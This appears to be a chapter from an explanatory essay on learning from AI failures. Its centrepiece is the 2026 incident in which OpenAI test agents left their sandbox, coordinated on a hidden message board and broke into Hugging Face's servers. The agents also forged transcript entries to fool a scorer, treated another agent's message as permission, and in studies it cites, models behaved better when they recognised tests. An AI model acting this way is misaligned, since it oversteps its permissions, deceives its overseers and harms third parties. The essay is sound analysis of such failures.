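Responsibility can also become unclear before anything goes wrong. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom to someone who seemed to be having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended. Of those who thought four other people could hear, only 31 per cent did. If five people each had a 31 per cent chance of helping, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them helped would be:

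1 − 0.69^5 ≈ 0.84

Five bystanders would then be no more likely to produce help than one person alone. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility.

*Aligning AI Teams* (2026), by Srinivasan and colleagues, looked for the same effect in AI agents that had each gone through alignment training and were cooperating on software and consulting tasks. Teams behaved less safely than single agents, and diffusion of responsibility explained much of the difference. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on to others.

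Giving the agents a group chat or having them criticise one another's work did not reliably help. Teams became safer when the researchers named one agent as safety lead, or when a coordinating agent published a safety specification for the rest. *Aligning AI Teams* notes that Naumov and Tao, who studied a different version of diffusion of responsibility, similarly concluded in 2025 that giving one agent authority over the outcome can prevent it.

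An investigator who read the agents' logs one at a time might have missed this cause, because each agent could reasonably have assumed that another would deal with the problem. Srinivasan and colleagues found it by changing how the team was organised and watching what happened, without needing to understand the inside of any model. The experiment covered only two kinds of work, so nobody knows whether a safety lead would help as much in other teams.

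The result also suggests that responsibility is more useful when it is assigned before a failure, because a safety lead then knows that checking is its job and can help prevent the failure. In the 1838 law, Congress relied on courts to assign blame after people had died.

### Looking for causes inside a model

Experiments like this can show which conditions lead to a failure, but not what happens inside the model. Interpretability researchers try to find that out by looking for meaningful patterns in the model's internal states and working out which patterns affect which others. They then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes, because a pattern can accompany a behaviour without causing it.

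In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this approach to find one reason why Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku made things up. By default, the model tended to decline questions about people, but a pattern for familiar names suppressed that tendency. Sometimes the model recognised a name but lacked the answer, and it invented one. When the researchers artificially activated the pattern, the model made up facts about a person whose name it did not recognise.

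They also found that a model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong. When Claude added 36 and 59, one set of patterns estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. But Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one when asked how it had got the answer. The researchers' own method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

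In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied models that began to misbehave widely after training on a narrow set of bad answers. They found a pattern in the models' internal activity that was associated with toxic characters in the text the models had first learned from. Strengthening this pattern made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it made a misbehaving model behave better. This is good evidence that the pattern was part of the cause.

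Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could find a deliberately hidden cause. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, they trained a model to pursue a secret aim, which was to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine the model's internal states and training data, and they succeeded, while the fourth could only send it questions and failed. The three teams' success is encouraging, but they knew there was something to find, and searching the training data helped them as much as interpretability did.

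By 2026 developers were using interpretability to check new models before release. Anthropic linked some of Claude Mythos 5.2's choices to its awareness of being tested, but this was only a partial diagnosis because it did not show what the model would have done without that awareness. Anthropic had gone further in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal patterns related to being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that recognising the tests had made it look safer than it was.

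Researchers can therefore already use interpretability to find some causes, mainly when they know which behaviour they want to explain and can rerun the model. It is much less useful for explaining a single surprising failure by an agent that worked for hours with other agents, software and people. To explain such a failure, investigators also need complete, unaltered logs, which they did not have in the Hugging Face attack of July 2026.

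### Correcting a behaviour without knowing its mechanism

AI developers often correct a behaviour without knowing what causes it. They collect examples of the bad behaviour, train the model to respond differently, and check that it does. This would not count as learning from failure if learning required a full explanation of the failure.

That standard is too strict, because a remedy can work before people understand how. The separately driven feed pump protected boilers even if the engineer did not understand why low water was dangerous. William Redfield, a steamboat agent, wanted stronger boilers and qualified engineers rather than a remedy for each supposed cause. Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it worked.

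A correction counts as learning if it works in conditions other than those used to design it and if other people can apply it. The 1838 rule requiring crews to open the safety valve at every stop fails this test because it let the boiler water run low. Its drafters would have seen this danger if they had understood how boilers burst.

Developers can test a correction in a similar way by keeping some tasks out of training. Suppose a model cheats on 40 per cent of tasks, and training reduces this to 2 per cent on the training tasks but only to 30 per cent on the others. The model has mostly learned to behave well on the tasks it was trained on. If cheating falls to 3 per cent on both sets, the correction is more convincing, though the model might still recognise both as tests, as Claude Fable 5.2 may have done in peralice's experiments.

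Knowing the mechanism helps most when developers cannot test the situation that worries them. An engineer who knows that a lap joint bends can predict cracks in a boiler that has never failed. A developer who knows only that a model stopped cheating in tests has much less basis for predicting how it will behave with more power or less supervision. Until developers can explain such behaviour, they can rely more on precautions that work whatever the cause, such as limiting what an agent can access. A thick boiler wall similarly gave some protection against both corrosion and excess pressure.

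## One AI failure tested against the four conditions: OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating internally left their test environment and broke into the systems of the AI hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls this the most severe activity of its kind the company has found from its models.

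The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. After the attack, it let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

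### Two months of warnings

The first signs came during training in May. The table uses the dates in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Agents start leaving messages for one another, then reach the internet without permission | A team notices some of this in late May |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | Staff trace it to agents taking ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
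| 4 to 5 July | Heavy use by agents crashes a shared software service | Staff take the service offline and rebuild it; tests resume on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | Nothing |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident | The next day, OpenAI asks whether its own data is affected |
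| 19 July | A security tool raises another alert | Staff begin stopping the tests, and connect the alert to Hugging Face on 20 July |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits publicly that its models were involved | |

One team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the internet access more than six weeks before the attack. The staff who answered the alert on 27 June worked out that agents were using the shared service as a message board. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know about the message board or why it mattered, and they treated the outage as a security problem. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the agents' messages, but the agents had a new board within two days of the tests resuming.

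At Aberaman in 1864, people had seen the corrosion in two boilers but thought it too slight to matter. OpenAI made a similar mistake, and what some staff knew also did not reach the people deciding whether to restart the tests.

Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack itself while it was happening. The company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. On 19 July, eight days after the break-in began, the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems triggered an alert. In less than 13 hours, the agents had gone from running commands on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

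OpenAI could have detected the failure earlier because the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. It already had monitors that read such reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to make its monitors better at recognising this behaviour, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar kind. Even the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, did not prevent it. The failure was observable in time, but the people who could have stopped it did not understand what their colleagues and tools had found.

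### Earlier cases of the same behaviour

The attack happened once, but the behaviour behind it had appeared many times. Agents had already used other people's Hugging Face credentials on 13 and 26 May, in work unrelated to the July tests. OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the research model. It found that complex cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on. Serious cases of forbidden communication, such as passing data to other agents, had also become more common. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour, because agents that went out of bounds sometimes completed their tasks.

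More cases have come to light since. OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations by late September, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). California sued the company in November, alleging that experimental agents had escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, 2026).

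With so many agents involved, OpenAI could see a pattern. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before the attack none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Agents also used the board more when OpenAI let them reason for longer. No one could have found either pattern in a single agent's record. Together, the patterns suggest that long attempts at impossible tasks made agents more likely to use forbidden methods, a cause that developers can change.

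Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. These agents were reading one another's messages, so the attack gives much less data than 700 separate failures would, and it makes more sense to count it as one. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread between agents in a similar way.

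Outsiders cannot calculate a precise failure rate either, because OpenAI withheld some of the figures to protect its intellectual property. It launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were at least 20,000, no more than 6 per cent used the board.

In this case, the small failures were a warning of the larger one because they had the same cause. The agent that asked for a missing file in May and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were all looking for a way around a task they could not complete as intended. OpenAI had enough small failures to learn from before July, but it measured the trend only afterwards.

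### Why the damage stayed limited

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They obtained credentials for several internal systems and downloaded some private data and four private source code repositories. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's code, but the change never went into use. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or products. Hugging Face shut the agents out and could investigate what they had done, so the failure was bounded.

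OpenAI's safeguards deserve little of the credit. The company relied mainly on isolating the agents, but they got past that isolation before and after the July repairs. It also ran the tests without the filters and automatic reviews that protect its public products.

Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, but the attack had already slowed by then. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators' analysis had identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. They think an outside process probably ended the runs, since the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. The stop cannot have been a response to the attack, because OpenAI did not yet know about it.

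The harm was also limited because the agents were trying to pass a test, and many lost interest when Hugging Face's systems did not help them. Agents trying to destroy data could probably have done far more damage with the same access. Some agents refused to take part because they thought the attack was wrong, and some tried to stop others from transferring private data, but they were too few to stop the attack.

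Other agents then went further into OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a group of research computers and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

This episode also complicates the idea of finding the worst case by listing what an agent can reach. Many of the agents were permitted to use little beyond an isolated computer and a service for installing software. But that service could reach the internet, and the agents found ways to make it act for them, so a useful list would also have had to include everything the service could reach.

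OpenAI's tests let a failure harm another company, unlike the steamboat inspectors' cold-water tests. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

### How investigators traced the attack

The first step was to connect the two companies' evidence, because each had only part of it. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own incident, and had seen the same outside account in its investigation.

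OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July as a security incident. A security diagnosis could explain how the agents got in, but not why they had tried. By late August, OpenAI had identified four kinds of misbehaviour: cheating on tasks, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. In one example, an agent paused because it recognised that running commands on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as permission.

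Wijk and colleagues could study the agents' motives because OpenAI had saved their transcripts, including their full reasoning. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts and the message board. The agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers within hours of starting the board, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for using the wrong method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

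OpenAI emphasized agents looking for solutions online more, though it also reported that many carried on after they had the right answer. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them, while training agents to report an impossible task might have. The attack was also pointless, since OpenAI's version of the test did not check which method the agents had used.

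Because the agents believed they were being scored, they had a reason to alter the records of their actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained some false entries, in which an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious trials. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer rather than people, and they did not alter the record of their reasoning. The investigators could therefore reconstruct most of what had happened, though they may have missed subtler changes.

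Their investigation had other limits:

- OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. This left out the warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.
- The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well safeguards worked, or how OpenAI had responded.
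- There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack. They found no sign that it lied to them, but it made mistakes and sometimes described the agents' conduct too charitably.
- They could not run new experiments on the research model, because OpenAI had shut it down.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues said it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

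Outsiders can therefore be fairly confident about what the agents did in those few days and why. But they have to rely on OpenAI's account of how training produced the behaviour, and knowing that matters more for preventing it in the next model. One way to check the account would be to remove parts of the training data and see what changes. METR has suggested such experiments, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

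### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its weights within a week of the alert on 19 July. It then made broader changes:

- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs and tests continued. The pause was therefore only partial.
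- It isolated research agents more strictly and cut back their routes to the internet.
- It required monitoring of visible reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests.
- It told staff who receive the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
- It set out to define more clearly who must hear about misbehaviour, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.
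- It began expanding training that rewards agents for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken, and teaches them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

The 30-minute rule would have made a difference on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. If they had paused everything by 12:33, the pause would have come more than two hours before the theft of the 956 secrets, which OpenAI dates to 14:43.

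The rule less clearly addresses the alert of 27 June. That alert was real, and staff correctly identified its cause, but they judged that the run could continue. The new escalation rules matter more here, because OpenAI plans to make unauthorised coordination between agents a reason to involve other teams.

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and controls used in its public products could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise its systems during ExploitGym. This result may not hold for the research model that did most of the damage.

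An incident in September tested the new safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The isolation had failed again, but this time OpenAI detected the failure and stopped work. By November it had a control system that could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. One successful response is encouraging, but it's far too little evidence to show how often the new system would miss an escape.

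### Remaining questions and internal use

OpenAI has not fully explained why it kept testing after the early warnings. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, reported that Senator Josh Hawley called this decision reckless and gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions. OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some early signals, and said in August that it was still reviewing how staff had handled them.

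Other critics want more evidence. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had not published its exact instructions to the agents. Wijk and colleagues saw those instructions and reported that OpenAI had clearly told each agent to use only one specified flaw. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for allowing an independent investigation.

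California's lawsuit may reveal more. The state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*) and of making deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*). These are allegations, and a court could hold OpenAI responsible without learning how training produced the behaviour. The presumption of negligence in the steamboat law of 1838 had the same weakness.

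The attack also came before the research model was released. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used the model, yet its agents harmed another company. Any measure of exposure should therefore include a developer's internal runs as well as customer use. However, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules might not cover a model used only internally.

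OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to the public. The model that attacked Hugging Face was still in research, so both reviews would have come too late. Preventing a similar attack depends on controls that apply while developers are training and testing a model.

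## The argument that advanced AI must be safe on the first critical attempt

After the attack on Hugging Face, people could still investigate what had happened and change their systems. A more capable system might do damage that left nobody able to do either. A well-known argument starts from that possibility and concludes that people cannot rely on trial and error to make advanced AI safe. It concerns the critical attempt, the first use of an AI system that could cause irreversible catastrophe if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued something its developers did not intend. The argument has three premises:

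1. Some AI system will be the first that could cause irreversible catastrophe if it were misaligned.
2. Evidence from weaker systems does not settle how that system will behave.
3. People will not learn the lessons they need, and apply them, in time.

If all three premises are true, developers have to get that system right without the kind of failures that engineers learned from when building boilers. Bostrom had already argued that nobody can learn from a final failure. The premises about weaker systems and time are reasons why AI developers might be unprepared for such a failure.

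### Yudkowsky's and Wentworth's versions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the best-known version of this argument in 2022. He argued that the problem of making AI safe is so deadly because a failure at a dangerous level of ability kills everyone, so nobody can correct the mistake. With a hundred years and unlimited retries, he expected people to find out which ideas worked. If people already had a textbook from that future, he thought they could probably build a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, in six months.

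Yudkowsky defined the dangerous level by what a system could do, such as breaking into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. Developers can study weaker systems as much as they like, but they cannot train a dangerous one by letting it kill people and then labelling that outcome as bad. They have to train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. He also expected some problems to appear late, because a system has little reason to plan a takeover until it could succeed. He thought a careful developer could not simply wait, because he guessed that five others would reach the dangerous level within two years of the leading developer.

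Wentworth's version of the argument, in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, is that people who want to reduce the danger from AI should mostly work on cases where developers cannot make it safe by trying designs and fixing what goes wrong. He reasoned that where this method works, developers will probably use it and humanity will probably survive, so most of the danger lies in the cases where it fails.

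Hidden problems and slow harms like those of leaded petrol were two of his reasons why the method might fail. Another was that people may not know what to ask. He imagined somebody using an AI to design a cheap fusion generator. The generator works as promised and people everywhere build one, but nobody has asked whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. It could, and ordinary tests would never reveal this.

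Wentworth is right about where most of the danger lies, but that does not settle where effort does the most good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trial and error has an even chance of working for AI, and that humanity survives 95 per cent of the time if it works and 20 per cent of the time if it fails. The total risk is 42.5 per cent, and 40 points of it come from worlds where trial and error fails. Three projects might reduce it as follows:

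| Project | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|
| Remove a fiftieth of the risk in worlds where trial and error fails | 0.8 points |
| Halve the risk in worlds where it works | 1.25 points |
| Raise the chance that it works from 50 to 55 per cent | 3.75 points |

A reply to Wentworth in March 2026 emphasised the kind of project in the last row. People can influence whether trial and error works, for example by arranging to test superhuman systems only where people would survive a failure.

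### Whether an AI system could do irreversible damage

If any AI system ever becomes able to cause an irreversible catastrophe, one must be the first. The premise can be false only if no system ever gains that ability. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed case for doubting that any system will.

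They distinguished a system's capability from its power to change the world, and argued that people hand over power slowly. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. A system has to prove reliable at less important decisions before anyone lets it make consequential ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anybody put it in charge of a factory.

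Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk. They meant that further research might show the true risk is zero, which nobody could show about nuclear war. They also wanted the main defences to be outside the model, in well-protected computer networks and infrastructure, where they would help against human attackers as well as misaligned AI.

Slow adoption is good evidence about how fast AI will change the economy, but much weaker evidence about the worst thing a system could do. An agent that escapes from a test can do damage without going through organizational adoption. No customer had adopted the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and OpenAI had not given its agents any authority over another company's servers. Kapoor and Narayanan later made a similar point about misuse in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*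 (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), where they acknowledged that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

The paperclip example also assumes that a dangerous system would fail its early tests, but a system that recognised the tests might pass them. Narayanan and Kapoor expected deception to be handled as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to look for signs of it. Developers now do both, but AISI's results from December 2026 suggest that monitoring is getting harder. The 2025 essay also left out military AI, which armed forces have already used to help choose targets during a war.

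Their case therefore depends heavily on defences outside the model. In the 2026 essay they argued that society had coped before with tools that found software flaws far faster than people could, because defenders used the tools too. But they admitted that governments had done little to strengthen schools, hospitals and power grids, and blamed the American government's difficulty in passing laws, allocating money and coordinating its agencies. If they are right that safety depends on such defences, society is still exposed because it has mostly not built them.

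Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, doubted there would be one decisive moment of the kind Yudkowsky described. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", he agreed that AI systems could deliberately and permanently take control from humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. But he thought weaker systems would come first and would either do serious harm in more ordinary ways or greatly speed up research. Developers would then face a series of increasingly dangerous attempts.

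If the danger grows a little with each model, warnings are more likely, but the critical attempt is harder to recognise. Developers who knew which launch was the dangerous one could prepare for it as engineers prepare for a rocket launch. Otherwise, they might make the critical attempt during what looked like a routine test.

### Having no second try and learning nothing beforehand

Christiano agreed that developers must succeed on the first critical try, but rejected the claim that they cannot learn anything useful from experiments before it. He accused Yudkowsky of blurring the two claims.

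Passengers killed by a steamboat boiler explosion had no second chance, but inspectors could test the boilers with cold water before anyone went on board. The test was more valuable because deaths from an explosion could not be undone.

Christiano pointed out that researchers could already build small models of alignment failures and work on unsolved problems in theory and interpretability. They can also study deception before any system is good enough at it to be dangerous. Yudkowsky had worried that deception would hide any later problems. Christiano replied that once researchers solve deception, they can study those problems too.

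He still worried about the outcome. In most fields, companies have to solve the problems that stop their products from working. But they can probably build profitable AI without solving alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people intend, so nothing forces them to solve it before they build something dangerous. He concluded that having no second try makes the problem much harder for institutions but not much harder for science.

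Yudkowsky doubted whether people would agree on what the behaviour of weaker systems meant, though he did not deny that it provides information. In an online exchange, Yudkowsky (2016) replied to a suggestion that the difficulty of alignment was an empirical question, and worried about whether anyone could answer it before the "mission-critical stage". If simple systems misbehaved, for instance, an optimist could say that more capable ones would not, and the world might end before anyone found out who was right.

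Once developers are nearly sure that a safety method works on today's systems, one good experiment on whether it carries over to the critical system raises their overall confidence more than any number of further tests on today's systems. Suppose they are 99 per cent confident that the method works on today's systems and think that, if it does, it has a 70 per cent chance of working on the critical one. Their overall confidence is 69 per cent. If thousands more tests on today's systems raise the 99 per cent to 99.9, overall confidence rises only to 70 per cent. If experiments on how well the method carries over raise the 70 per cent to 80, overall confidence rises to 79 per cent.

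### Harms's estimate

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds* (2025), Max Harms, an AI safety researcher and novelist, tried to imagine trial and error working. He described Yunna, an AI roughly equal to a thousand very clever people working together at high speed. Her developers have trained her to be corrigible, meaning that she accepts correction and lets people shut her down. The training is imperfect, but her developers are extremely cautious, can read her thoughts as ordinary language, and set traps to catch her misbehaving. Harms asked whether they could gradually make her fully corrigible.

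He thought that trying this would be reckless and would probably fail. His disagreement with Wentworth was about whether anyone could know that it would fail. He grouped Wentworth's reasons into three dangers and guessed how likely each was to ruin the project: 25 per cent for a sudden jump in ability, 50 per cent for deception and hidden problems, and 70 per cent for confusion about what corrigibility really is. The chance of avoiding all three is:

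0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.11

Harms presented these numbers as thinking aloud. The multiplication also assumes that the dangers are independent. If they tended to occur together, the chance of success could be as high as 30 per cent, because most projects ruined by deception would also have been ruined by confusion. If they tended to occur separately, the chance could be close to zero.

A critic commenting on Harms's post objected that training could reward Yunna for sounding as if she had searched her own mind for bad intentions, but not for actually searching it. Harms compared her to a student taking algebra tests. The student might be cheating or relying on a few tricks, but a teacher who sets harder questions and watches for cheating gets better evidence each time. The critic replied that when people can't observe something and measure a stand-in, they often misunderstand how the two are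 related, so the result may mislead them.

Experience with real models supports parts of both positions. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less when its instructions described the task as a test, so its test results could easily have misled people. But peralice discovered this with a simple experiment, much as Harms's teacher might catch a student who behaves only while the teacher is in the room.

The March 2026 reply to Wentworth extended the problem to every technical plan. Nobody can test a plan on a superhuman system before one exists, so every plan extrapolates from something else. This applies to theoretical work as well as to experiments on weaker models, since theorists also base their ideas on a world without superintelligence. The need to extrapolate is therefore a poor reason to prefer theory to experiment, and a better reason to keep each step small and find out how far results carry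 over.

### How well alignment training carries over

Researchers tested this in several ways in 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and trained small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Five agents worked on each kind of misbehaviour for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes to train a model on one processor, and the agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

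The researchers measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score each method closed:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.9 would have closed 75 per cent of the gap. Each kind of misbehaviour had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results using a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. The table gives the best result for each kind, from the full paper by Chen and colleagues.

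| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it privately knows is false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it reads | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Treats people differently by group | 60% |
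| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the methods work, because each is the best of many attempts, typically about 150, and the top result was probably due partly to luck. Stronger evidence comes from tests that the agents had never seen, where the top method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model. The gains remained when the researchers applied selected methods to other models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Methods that the agents had developed with only one test did not generalise. The training may also have made the small models worse at following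 instructions, since their scores fell in all ten cases, though each fall was within the margin of error.

Chen and colleagues also tried having one model improve the alignment of a more capable one, which is closer to what developers would need for a critical attempt. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that version's score in an automated audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model after all of Anthropic's training. But Opus 4.8 was only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, and the audit covered only the ten known failures.

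*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) compared kinds of training on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour to about zero in a test where the model itself faced fictional dilemmas, which is a very different task. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution (its statement of how Claude should act and why) and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits, so developers who looked only at the test could have chosen the wrong method.

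Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, was less encouraging, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His view deserves weight because Anthropic relies on this training and has reason to hope that it generalises well. It is also compatible with the other results, since Chen and colleagues searched for methods that worked on several different tests, and Kutasov and colleagues found that some kinds of training generalise while others do not.

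Together these studies are evidence against the claim that nothing learned from weaker models applies to stronger ones. They do not cover the step that most worried Yudkowsky. In the experiments with small models, even the larger ones were far too weak to seize power, so the experiments did not test whether a model behaves well when it could succeed in misbehaving. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether their gains would survive extensive later training on other tasks.

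Christiano questioned whether developers would ever need to take such a large step. They keep training models as ability gradually increases, so good behaviour only has to carry over from each model to the next. Suppose it does so 98 per cent of the time. Over 20 models, the chance that it carries over every time is 0.98^20, or about 67 per cent. If developers notice and correct nine out of ten failures along the way, the chance rises to about 96 per cent. Small steps are therefore much safer when developers can see what went wrong at each one.

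### Gradual release

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains that the company once expected AI to leap suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world. The only way to practise for such a leap was to treat weak systems as if they were dangerous, as OpenAI did when it at first withheld its language model GPT-2. It later came to expect a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, so it releases each one, learns from how people use it, and applies the lessons to the next. This also gives society time to adapt.

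The company described insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones. If a model's risks became unacceptable, the company might test it only in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, complained that OpenAI's post put the burden of proof in the wrong place by subtly favouring the release of models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). That standard would be hard to apply safely to a critical attempt, because the most convincing evidence of danger might come only from the catastrophe.

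OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case in which gradual use worked. A small number of staff had begun using a model that could work alone for very long periods. It was more persistent than earlier models and sometimes got round restrictions that would have stopped those models, but OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

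Here one company went through the whole process of learning from a failure, which depended on few people using the model and somebody watching it. OpenAI published the account on 20 July, the same day its staff linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The company had learned to be careful when staff used a persistent model for their work, but had not applied the lesson everywhere such models ran.

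Gradual release therefore answers part of the argument. Developers have to extrapolate less far, and they discover failures that tests miss. But gradual release doesn't limit how much harm those failures can do. Releasing a model that could escape and do irreversible damage is still a critical attempt, even if only ten people have access.

### Whether lessons arrive in time

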